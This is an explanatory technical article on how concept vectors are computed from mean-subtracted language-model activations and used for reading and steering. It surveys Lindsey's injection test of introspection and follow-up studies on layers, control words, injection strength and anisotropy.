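# Concept vectors from mean-subtracted activations: extraction, control words and changing weights

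## What is a concept vector, and what is it used for?

A concept vector is a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as bread or justice, inside a language model. To compute one, researchers give the model a prompt about a noun, record its activations (the numbers it produces) at one layer, and subtract the average activations for a set of other nouns. The result is a direction in the model's internal space. Researchers can compare the model's later activations with this direction to see whether the concept is present, or add the vector to those activations to see how the output changes.

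### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might split "aquariums" into "aqu", "ari" and "ums". It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers that each alter them. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

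A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights, which stay the same for every prompt. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position for a given input. In GPT-2-XL, each list has 1,600 entries. The prompts "Tell me about bread" and "Tell me about justice" produce different activations.

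Layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, the activation that each layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of all the layers so far. In a toy model with three numbers per token, a token might enter as (1, 0, 2). A layer that outputs (0, 3, −1) then leaves (1, 3, 1) in the stream for the next layer. Real streams hold hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a vector an experimenter adds at one layer can affect every later layer.

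A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow with a direction and a length. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of length. It is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1. It is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), 0 for the perpendicular vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Unlike in two dimensions, two directions drawn at random in 1,600 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0, so a value of 0.3 would be much larger than chance would usually produce.

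### Concepts as directions

The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a neural network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. If bread has a direction, then the more strongly the model represents bread, the further its activation lies along that direction. The same direction should represent bread in both a recipe and a poem.

Treating concepts as directions is an approximation. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version is false, because several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and a single direction can't represent a circle. Other models place the numbers they use in addition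 along a spiral. The weak version has many supporting examples, including sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude and longitude of places. But finding a direction for one concept doesn't show that another concept has one, and it is hard to say what finding would refute the weak version.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, the place in that model, the definition of the concept and the dataset. Their review gives the example of researchers who trained a small model on records of Othello games, then tried to recover the state of the board from the model's activations with a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The readout was right 62–75% of the time when stones were labelled black or white, and 99% of the time when they were labelled "my stone" or "your stone". The activations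 did contain the information, but in a direction that matched the second definition of the concept.

### From word arithmetic to Lindsey's nouns

Arithmetic on word vectors made the idea popular. A word vector is a list of numbers that training assigns to a word, and it is the same in every sentence where the word appears. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported, in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, that the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is very close to the vector for "queen". The offset from "man" to "woman" behaves like a direction for gender. Such arithmetic is less general than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used collection of word vectors, reached 75% on analogy questions in one evaluation but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

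Word vectors also share a common component. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, averaged the vectors in each of several collections and found that the average was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector. Every word vector contains this component, so it can't help to tell words apart. Mu and Viswanath subtracted it, along with a few other directions that dominated the collection. Scores then rose by an average of 4% on 21 sentence similarity datasets, but by only 0.4% on analogies. They attribute the smaller gain to the way analogies already subtract one word vector from another, which cancels part of what the words share.

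*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) applied the subtraction to the activations of a running model. Its method, activation addition, records the activations for a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", at the same layer and subtracts one from the other. The experimenter multiplies the difference by a chosen number and adds it to the residual stream while the model processes another prompt. Adding the love vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of affection. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. GPT-2-XL is tiny by present standards, so these figures are of historical interest.

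A vector computed from a single pair of prompts also reflects incidental differences between them, such as length or tone. To reduce this effect, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter for the behaviour of interest and the other with the letter for its opposite. The results were uneven on Llama 2, an older family of open models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes by the developers) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector should have raised the corresponding probability but slightly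 lowered it, from 0.63 to 0.60.

Pairs work for behaviours that have an opposite, but most nouns, such as "bread", have none. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) replaced the opposite with an average. Lindsey prompted each model with "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activation just before the reply began, and subtracted the mean activation for other words. The same protocol works for any noun and any model. As Lindsey notes, the negative of such a vector has no obvious meaning, whereas the negative of "Love" minus "Hate" plainly points towards hate.

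Researchers have since studied the internal representations of other kinds of concepts in newer models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and explored what they imply for the model's behaviour.

### Reading and writing

Reading with a concept vector means measuring how closely an activation aligns with it, using either cosine similarity or the dot product, which also grows with the length of the activation. Lindsey used cosine similarity to test whether a model can control its own activations. Lindsey told the model to copy an unrelated sentence while "thinking about" aquariums, then compared the activation at each token of that sentence with the vector for "aquariums". The alignment was high on some tokens. It was lower when Lindsey told the model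 not to think about aquariums, but still slightly above the level for unrelated words.

Readings at single tokens are noisy. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (*The SuperActivator Mechanism*, 2025) scored tokens by their dot product with concept vectors obtained by methods other than mean subtraction. On a set of labelled images, where each token corresponds to a patch of the picture, they set a threshold that only 2% of the tokens outside a concept exceeded. Even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens in the concept exceeded it. Yet most images that contained the concept had at least one token with a very high score. A few very high readings are therefore better evidence of a concept than a moderate average, and a low reading at one token is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

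Writing means adding the vector to the residual stream while the model runs, which researchers call injection or activation steering. If h is the activation at some layer and token, v the concept vector and α the injection strength, the model continues its computation from h + αv instead of h. The experimenter chooses the layer, the token positions and α. If adding the vector makes the model talk about weddings, the direction affects what the model does. Reading cannot show this, because a high cosine similarity only shows that a direction accompanies a concept, and the model might not use that direction.

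A vector that works for reading or for writing may not work for the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the two uses treat the same list of numbers as two different mathematical objects. Suppose that activations have two entries and we record the first in units half as large, so that every activation (a, b) becomes (2a, b). A vector for writing is a displacement between activations, so it changes in the same way, and (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). A vector for reading must give the same score as before. With (1, 1) that score was a + b, and getting a + b from (2a, b) requires (½, 1). The two vectors began as the same pair of numbers and now differ. They are guaranteed to stay the same only if every allowed change preserves lengths and angles. Cosine similarity has a related weakness, because stretching one axis changes the angles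 between activations. A researcher who uses one vector for both purposes is making an extra assumption about the geometry of the activations, usually without stating it.

### The injection test

Lindsey's main experiment adds concept vectors to a model's activations to test whether the model can report on them. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the residual stream while the model read the question and wrote its answer. A trial counted as a success if the answer was coherent, affirmed the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two strongest models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds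 of the way up. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so guessing is unlikely to explain even this low success rate. At the same strength, the vectors did not raise the rate of affirmative answers to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the successes either. When the injection was too weak, the model usually reported nothing, and when it was too strong, the model rambled about the concept or produced garbled text.

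That rate comes from a 2025 model with no special training for the task. Rivera and Africa (2025) showed in *Steering Awareness* that models can be trained to detect injected concepts. The best of their seven fine-tuned models detected 95.5% of injected concepts it had not seen in training, with no false positives.

### Vectors from weights that change

Lindsey ran the reading and writing experiments on finished models, whose weights stayed fixed while the vectors were in use. Rivera and Africa instead trained a model to detect its own concept vectors. Training changes the weights, which determine the activations used to compute the vectors, so a vector computed before training may no longer match the model's representation of the concept afterwards. *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, by Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, illustrates this problem with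 the word "car". If researchers compute the vector for "car" and then train the model to name it, the model may learn to do so while its own representation of "car" changes. A correct answer would then no longer show that the model can recognise its current representation of a car. Training also makes readings harder to interpret. If activations align less well with the "car" vector after training, the model may be representing cars more weakly, or just as strongly in a different direction.

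## How is a concept vector computed from a noun?

### The recipe

The recipe takes one run of the model for the noun and one for each control noun. The model writes no reply in these runs, and the researcher only records the activations it produces while reading. Lindsey's version has five steps:

1. Put the noun, in lowercase, into the prompt "Tell me about {word}".
2. Wrap the prompt in the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is to speak. The text ends by opening the assistant's turn, so the next token would be the first token of the reply.
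3. Run the model on this text and record the residual stream at the chosen layer, at the last token.
4. Do the same for every control noun, at the same layer, and average the activations.
5. Subtract this average from the noun's activation.

If h(c) is the activation for the noun c, and b₁ to bₙ are the n control nouns, the concept vector is

v(c) = h(c) − (1/n) · [h(b₁) + h(b₂) + … + h(bₙ)]

The subtraction removes what the activations have in common whatever the noun. In pseudocode:

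```
activation(word, layer):
    text = chat_template("Tell me about " + lowercase(word))
    run the model on text, without generating a reply
    return residual_stream[layer][last token]

control_average = mean of activation(b, layer) for b in control_nouns
v = activation("bread", layer) - control_average

# later, while the model reads another prompt, at the same layer:
h = h + strength * v
```

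Suppose that activations have only three entries, and that the control nouns are "desks", "rivers" and "courage":

| Noun | Activation |
|---|---|
| bread | (10, 4, 5) |
| desks | (9, 1, 2) |
| rivers | (11, 0, 1) |
| courage | (10, 2, 0) |

The control average is (10, 1, 1), so the vector for "bread" is (10, 4, 5) − (10, 1, 1) = (0, 3, 4). The subtraction cancels the first entry, which is large for every noun, and leaves the other two positive because they are larger for "bread" than for the control nouns.

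The same control average works for every noun at a given layer, so each additional vector requires only one short run. Rivera and Africa needed about half an hour per model for 500 concepts and the baseline.

### The word lists

Lindsey's control list has 100 entries, including objects (desks, gondolas), natural things (rivers, fog) and abstractions (justice, patience). The concept vectors for the main experiments came from a separate list of 50 words, such as bread, trumpets, aquariums and secrecy. Both lists capitalize the words, but the prompts use lowercase. This matters because a model may split "Bread" and "bread" into different tokens. "Butterflies" appears twice in the control list, so the list has 99 distinct words and "butterflies" is counted twice in the average.

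Rivera and Africa averaged over 152 entries, which they describe as household objects and common items, though rivers, forests and mountains are among them. "Glass" and "bag" appear twice. "Bridge" and "statue" are in the control list and also among the concepts that the researchers used to test their models. That sounds like a mistake, but it does almost no harm. If the noun c is one of the n control nouns, the formula becomes

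v(c) = (1 − 1/n) · [h(c) − the average over the other n − 1 control nouns]

Including the noun in the control list doesn't change the concept vector's direction. With 152 entries in the list, it shortens the vector by less than 1%.

Thompson and colleagues tried to choose nouns statistically similar to Lindsey's. They found 36 of Lindsey's 150 nouns in the MRC Psycholinguistic Database, which records properties such as how abstract a word is and how easily people can picture it. They then took the 570 other nouns whose ratings were most similar to those of the 36, and dropped 70 that were ambiguous, too close to another noun or likely to trigger a model's safeguards. They randomly split the remaining 500 into 100 control nouns and 400 concept nouns, so both groups come from the same population.

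### Why the last token?

A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. By the last token, the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to produce the first token of its reply. If the prompt asks about bread, the activation at the last token should contain much of the information the model needs to begin a reply about bread.

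The last token is also the same for every noun. In Lindsey's transcripts, it is the colon after the word "Assistant". In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Thompson and colleagues read the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Because the token is fixed, the researcher doesn't have to choose which token of "aquariums" to read, and a difference between the activations for two nouns can't come from the token itself.

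Lindsey notes that the vector comes from a context in which the model is about to talk about the word, so it may contain something like a plan to talk about bread as well as a representation of bread. Thompson and colleagues suggest that such a plan could produce false successes in the injection test, because a model that answers "yes" can go on to mention bread naturally. In their pilot tests, an untrained model detected injections less often when they asked for only a one-word yes or no. Lindsey found contrary evidence with a prompt that invited Claude Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model did not need to say "yes" in order to mention bread, but it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials, close to the original rate.

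Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, instead gave the model the text "Here is a word:" followed by the noun, and averaged the activations over the noun's own tokens. The resulting vector should depend less on any plan to reply, since the text contains no request. But the tokens differ from noun to noun, so the vector can also reflect the noun's spelling and how it is split into tokens.

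*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over all the tokens of the prompt. In a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", the first three words come before the noun, so their activations are the same whatever the noun is. If all prompts have the same number of tokens, these activations cancel in the subtraction, and including them only makes the vector shorter. If some nouns split into more tokens than others, the first three words have different weights in different averages and don't cancel completely. A later paper, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), uses only the last token's activations.

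Researchers can inject a vector at a different token from the one where they read it. Lindsey injected from just before the question to the end of the reply. Thompson and colleagues injected only while the model read the prompt, so that the vector would not act directly on each word of the answer. Rivera and Africa injected at a single token, usually the last in the prompt. When they varied the position in Gemma 2 9B, a smaller and older Google model, it detected 88% of injections at the first token, 93% at a middle token and 84% at the last. The vector therefore still works at positions other than the one it came from, at least in a model trained to detect it.

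### Choosing the layer

Each layer has its own activations, so the method gives a different vector at each layer. Researchers usually inject a vector at the layer it came from.

The last-token method works poorly in very early layers. In most current models, the numbers that enter the first layer at the colon are the same for every noun, so subtracting the mean would leave only zeros. Information about the noun reaches the colon through attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The drawback of very late layers is that a vector added so close to the output can put the word into the reply without much further processing. When Lindsey injected vectors late in Claude Opus 4.1, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising that anyone had injected a thought.

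Lindsey's best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, lies between these extremes. Lindsey recorded and injected each vector at the same layer, so this layer may work best because its vectors represent their concepts better, or because later layers make better use of a vector injected there.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the test on Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. The model most often both detected and named the concept at layer 37 of 62. Detection alone was best in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the late layers. The researchers measured naming separately by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and letting it fill in the concept. Layer 37 is therefore a compromise, and a researcher interested only in naming would choose a later layer. Thompson and colleagues used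 layer 42 of the same model, based on Lindsey's result and the intuition that concept-level representations are in the middle-to-late layers.

Rivera and Africa trained and tested models at four depths. Gemma 2 9B detected at least 95% of injections at 50%, 67% and 83% of its depth. At 25%, training failed, and the model reported an injection on every trial that had none. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, was more sensitive to depth. It detected 35% of injections at half depth, 88% at two-thirds and 77% at 83%.

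Early layers work best in tasks that ask the model where an injection happened. Rubin and colleagues showed the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked which one they had altered. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they injected at the first layer (layer 0), but only 37.7% at layer 6 of 64, with the same relative strength. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Llama 3.1 8B picked the right sentence out of ten with up to 88% accuracy for injections at layer 2, but its accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 8. Half of the vectors in the OLMo experiment were random directions, so its result is better evidence of where a disturbance is easiest to locate than of where the model represents concepts. Still, two-thirds depth is a sensible default only for experiments that resemble Lindsey's.

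Results vary so much with the layer that a researcher who tries many layers and reports the best one will overstate the model's ability. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* by choosing the layer and strength on one set of tokens and measuring accuracy on another.

### How the versions differ

The studies share the subtraction but differ in almost everything around it:

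| Study | Model | Activation read | Control words | Layer | Vector length and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude models | last token | 100 entries, 99 distinct | about two-thirds depth in Opus 4.1 | raw; 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | last token | 100 | 37 of 62 | raw, mean length 4,664; usually 4 |
| Rivera and Africa | seven models, 7 to 70 billion weights | last token | 152 entries | about two-thirds depth | raw; 0.5 to 16 |
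| Thompson and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | last token | 100 | 42 of 62 | raw; 1 |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama and Gemma 4 models | last token | 50 | every third layer | unit length; 1 to 250 |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | last token | English vocabulary words | chosen by calibration | multiple of the current activation's length |
| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B and 32B | average over the noun's tokens | 99 | five layers, from the first to three-quarters depth | multiple of a typical activation's length; 0.25 to 4 |

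Some researchers don't use control nouns. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, paired "Please talk about cats" with "Please talk about anything", added various openings for the reply, and recorded the activations for each pair. They then took the principal component, the direction along which the centred activations vary most. The "anything" prompt replaces the control set. The resulting "cat" vector made the model talk about cats unprompted, so this method also produces usable vectors.

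Rivera and Africa compared the directions that different methods give for the same concepts. Replacing the average with a geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers, gave vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the original ones. A logistic regression trained to tell the concept's activations from the baseline's gave 0.86, and the first principal component of the concept's activations gave only 0.29. A model trained to detect mean-subtracted vectors detected 96%, 91% and 1% of these three kinds, even though all had the same length. The 1% rate shows that two vectors labelled "bread" can be nearly unrelated if the methods differ enough, but not that principal components fail to represent concepts, because the model had learned to detect other directions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues built their principal components from contrasting pairs of prompts, so the 0.29 similarity may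 not apply to theirs.

### What a strength of 4 means

The effect of a given injection strength depends on the vector's length, for which there are three common conventions. A raw vector keeps the length that the subtraction gave it. A unit vector is the raw vector divided by its length, which makes its length 1. In the third convention, the researcher multiplies the unit vector by the length of an activation, so the strength is the size of the injection relative to what is already in the residual stream.

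Take the "bread" vector from the example, (0, 3, 4), which has length 5. Suppose that a researcher injects it into the activation (8, 6, 0), which has length 10, and that 10 is also the typical length at that layer. A strength of 4 then gives:

| Convention | What the researcher adds | Length added | Compared with the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | (0, 12, 16) | 20 | 2 times as long |
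| Unit vector | (0, 2.4, 3.2) | 4 | 0.4 times as long |
| Scaled to typical length | (0, 24, 32) | 40 | 4 times as long |

The gap is much wider in real models. The raw vectors that Macar and colleagues computed for Gemma 3 27B have 5,376 entries and an average length of 4,664, so a strength of 4 adds a vector of length about 18,700. With a unit vector, the same strength would add a vector of length 4, which is less than a thousandth of the average raw vector's length and would probably have no noticeable effect.

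A length of 4 can be large in another model. The 88% accuracy in *Detecting the Disturbance* came from injecting a unit vector at a strength of 5. Rubin and colleagues measured activations at the same layer of the same model and found a median length of 2.464. The injection was therefore about 2.03 times as long as the median activation (5/2.464), comparable to a strength of 2 in Rubin and colleagues' units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that researchers conventionally report strengths in raw units, although activations get longer as models get bigger. A strength copied from one paper to another may be far too weak or far too strong.

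One advantage of raw vectors is that a strength of 1 has a clear meaning. In the example, adding the "bread" vector to the control average gives (10, 1, 1) + (0, 3, 4) = (10, 4, 5), exactly the activation for "bread". At strength 4 the result is (10, 13, 17), far beyond the noun's own activation. Thompson and colleagues object to Lindsey's higher strengths because a model might detect that the numbers are abnormally large without detecting that they represent bread. They trained and tested their own models at strength 1.

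Raw vectors also differ in length between nouns, by about 982 on either side of the average in Gemma 3 27B. At strength 4, a vector at the upper end of that range adds about 22,600 and one at the lower end about 14,700, so some injections are about 50% larger than others. Dividing each vector by its length removes this difference. But the length may be informative, since it measures how far the noun's activation lies from the control average, and Rivera and Africa deliberately kept it. Macar and colleagues tested whether length explained why the model detected some concepts more often than others, and ruled it out.

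An injected vector's length relative to the activation shows how drastic the injection is. Most current models rescale an activation before each part of a layer uses it, so its direction matters more than its length. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation and r times as long, the cosine similarity between the new activation and the vector is r/√(1 + r²), which is 0.10 for r = 0.1, 0.71 for r = 1 and 0.97 for r = 4. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests values of r from 0 to 1. At r = 4, which Rubin and colleagues used for their main result, the new activation points in almost the same direction as the vector.

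Researchers must also choose which activation length to scale the injection by. Zou and colleagues use the length of the activation they are changing, whereas Rubin and colleagues use the median length over the tokens of nine ordinary sentences. If a token's activation is three times as long as the median, its injection is three times as large under the first rule as under the second. The choice matters more in models whose activation lengths vary more. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared activations at the last token of many prompts and found that their lengths are fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but vary much more in Gemma models. Rubin and colleagues caution that the same relative strength may disrupt one checkpoint more than another even when the lengths are matched.

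## What does subtracting the control average remove?

The subtraction removes whatever the noun's activation has in common with the average control activation. In many models this is most of the activation, because activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, a property that researchers call anisotropy.

### The shared offset

To measure anisotropy, researchers pick random pairs of activations and average their cosine similarities. If activations pointed equally in all directions, the average would be close to 0. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann ran this test on 21 models, including the Qwen3 family, using sentences in ten languages (*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, 2026). In the middle layers the average was generally above 0.85, though it dipped to 0.57 in one model. It reached 0.99 in Qwen3 8B and SmolLM3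 3B. In most families it rose quickly over the first layers, stayed high, and fell sharply in the last two layers.

A model can distinguish unrelated tokens even when their activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99, because a small part of each activation can carry all the differences between them. Suppose two activations share an offset of length S, and each also has its own part of length R, perpendicular to the offset and to the other's part. Their cosine similarity is then S²/(S² + R²), which is 0.99 when R is about a tenth of S.

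The "bread" example from the previous section shows the effect on a small scale. The control average there was (10, 1, 1), and the large first entry acts as the offset:

| Noun | Cosine similarity with "bread", raw activations | After subtracting the control average |
|---|---|---|
| desks | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| rivers | 0.88 | −0.42 |
| courage | 0.89 | −0.14 |

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses another measure alongside the average cosine: the length of the mean activation divided by the average length of the activations. A value near 1 means that a single shared direction dominates. For these four nouns, the value is 0.98.

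The size of the offset varies between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last activations of different prompts and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in a Pythia model, but only about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model. Noun prompts should have more in common than the prompts in that comparison, since they differ in only one word and the researcher reads them all at the same token. Subtracting the control average should therefore remove something even in a model with little general anisotropy.

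The offset matters for injection because the activation receiving the vector already has one. Adding the raw "bread" activation to the control average gives (20, 5, 6), which doubles the first entry. The sum's cosine similarity with the "bread" direction, (0, 3, 4), is 0.36. Adding the concept vector instead gives (10, 4, 5), with a similarity of 0.54.

### The decomposition and its assumptions

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, set out the algebra behind the subtraction. They wanted a vector for a whole dataset, such as a collection of fantasy stories, which has no obvious opposite to subtract. They treated each activation x as a sum of three parts:

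x = αf + s + r

Here f is the direction for the concept, α is how strongly the text expresses it, s is the shared offset, and r is the remainder, which holds whatever is peculiar to that text. The concept part can then be isolated in four steps:

1. Average the activations over the target texts. The result is the average α times f, plus s, plus the average remainder.
2. Use enough texts for the remainders to cancel, which leaves αf + s, with α now the average strength.
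3. Average the activations over a sample of general text. This approximates s.
4. Subtract the general average from the target average, which leaves αf.

Each step depends on an assumption:

- **The parts add up, and the offset is the same for all texts.** If stories had a different offset from news articles, the difference would stay in the vector.
- **The concept has one direction, and texts differ only in how far they lie along it.** A concept that the model represents as a circle, like the days of the week, doesn't fit.
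- **The remainders are independent and average to zero.** The average remainder then shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so with 200 texts it is about a fourteenth as long as a single one.
- **The general texts average to the offset alone.** Anything else they have in common ends up in the vector with a minus sign.

These assumptions failed in the genre experiment by Jorgensen and colleagues, where GPT-3.5 wrote all the stories, at no more than ten lines each, and the general texts were web pages. At layer 1 of GPT-2-XL, the centred vector for sports stories (the one with the general average subtracted) pointed towards tokens such as "swirling", "pounding", "flames" and "longing", which suggest florid prose more than sport. The fantasy vector pointed away from "News", "Advertisement" and "Reply", so it partly encoded that a text was not a web page.

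### How much the subtraction helps

The method worked much better deeper in GPT-2-XL. At layer 29, Jorgensen and colleagues ranked tokens by their dot product with each genre's vector. Without the subtraction, the offset was large enough to hide the genre, and fantasy, science fiction and sports all had the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With the subtraction, the top five included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, "humankind" and "interstellar" for science fiction, and "victorious" and "cheering" for sports.

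They also tested whether centred vectors change the behaviour of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For each of six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating from English to French, they averaged activations over worked examples. They then added the result while the model answered a question without examples. At layer 15, average accuracy was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating, while tasks such as forming plurals or antonyms improved only slightly.

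Centring did not help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues suspected it would help most where anisotropy was strongest, but differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict where it helped. The decomposition explains why subtracting an average can work, but not how much improvement to expect. Both models are also old and small by current standards.

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) recorded activations for 5,000 nouns in eight models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They then predicted how similar two nouns' activations were from other measures of similarity, including word vectors, the activations of other models, and the model's own choices of related words. The predictions explained 50% of the variance with raw activations and 59% after the researchers subtracted the vocabulary's mean. At the best layers, subtracting the mean raised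 this only from 67% to 69%, so the raw activations already contained much of the same structure.

### What disappears from a noun's activation

In the noun recipe, let k(c) be the concept part for the noun c and r(c) its remainder, so that h(c) = s + k(c) + r(c). Subtracting the control average gives

v(c) = k(c) + r(c) − the average of k + r over the control nouns

Subtracting the control average removes the offset s exactly, even with a single control noun, as long as s is the same in every prompt. Besides the layer's general offset, s includes the effects of the chat template, the words "Tell me about", the request to explain something, the preparation to start a reply, and the topic being a noun.

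The offset that subtraction removes depends on the prompt. In the version by Rubin and colleagues, subtraction removes the effects of "Here is a word:". Training can also change the offset, so the control average should be computed with the same weights as the noun's activation.

### What stays besides the concept

Subtracting the control average leaves the noun's own remainder, r(c), in full. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged over many stories per genre, but the noun recipe uses a single prompt per noun, so r(c) doesn't average out. The control nouns' remainders are less of a problem. If 100 of them are unrelated, their average is only about a tenth as long as a typical one.

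Grammatical number is a simple example. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reprints Lindsey's 50 concept nouns, of which 33 are plurals, such as "aquariums" and "trumpets", and 17 are not, such as "bread" and "milk". Suppose being plural adds a vector p to the activation and 60% of the control nouns are plural. The control average then contains 0.6p. Subtracting it leaves 0.4p in the vector for "aquariums" and −0.6p in the vector for "bread", so the vectors for two plural nouns are slightly more alike than they would be from meaning alone. A different share of plurals in the control set would change these amounts, but no single control set can remove p from both vectors.

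Word frequency can remain after subtraction for the same reason. Mu and Viswanath removed both the mean and the dominant directions from older word vectors, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that those directions carried frequency rather than meaning. Current models also have dominant directions that remain after centring. At the layer of Qwen3 8B that Holmström and colleagues examined most closely, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance. At such layers, a classifier using only the other directions could still identify a token's language with 96–99% accuracy. The directions along which activations vary most may therefore have little to do with the property a researcher is looking for.

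How much spelling and word form matter probably depends on the model. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divided the activations of two models into thousands of local clusters. The clusters mostly grouped tokens of the same type in Gemma 2 2B, but mostly grouped tokens by meaning in Llama 3.1 8B. Reading activations at the last token, rather than at the noun's own tokens, gives some protection against spelling effects, because information about the noun's spelling can reach the last token only through attention.

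Subtracting the control average also leaves the noun's category in the vector. In Gemma 3 27B, the 500 concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.032, so the subtraction had removed nearly all of the direction they shared. But the similarities had a standard deviation of 0.281, compared with about 0.014 for random directions in a space with the same number of dimensions. Many pairs were therefore much more alike, or much more opposed, than random directions would be.

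A single direction accounted for 18.4% of the variance among these vectors. It nearly coincides with the direction that separates the concepts the model usually detects from those it usually misses. That second direction favours the tokens "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Prompts about concrete objects and science fall towards the factual end, and prompts about abstract concepts fall towards the other. Replacing this component in often-detected concepts with that of rarely detected ones lowered the detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%, so detection of a concept such as "bread" depends partly on a component it shares with many other concrete nouns.

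Such a shared direction can be part of the concept, so deleting it as well may damage the vector. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed vectors for four emotions in a speech model from differences between mean activations. With each vector scaled to length 1, one shared direction accounted for 61–64% of their total squared length. Removing it changed the cosine similarity between "angry" and "happy" from 0.69 to −0.56 at one layer, but steering with the "angry" vector then produced angry speech less often than no steering. Similarly, a "bread" vector might no longer represent bread if it lost everything that bread shares with other foods.

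### The answer the model is preparing

The last token comes just before the reply, so its activation can also reflect what kind of reply is coming. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), simple classifiers and regressions trained on activations from the prompt could predict the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps and the confidence of the answer. *LARFT* (2026) also predicted the length of a reply from the activation at its first token, mainly from about layer 10 onwards. If a model tends to write more about dynasties than about dust, the vectors for those two concepts will include that difference.

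There is less evidence for detailed plans. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict the next eight tokens of a model's reasoning from a single activation, and accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead. Some apparent planning of length may also come from the question, because in a task where longer inputs need longer answers, an activation that reflects the input's length will also predict the answer's length. A noun's vector is therefore more likely to contain broad features of the reply, such as its length or confidence, than the content of its later sentences.

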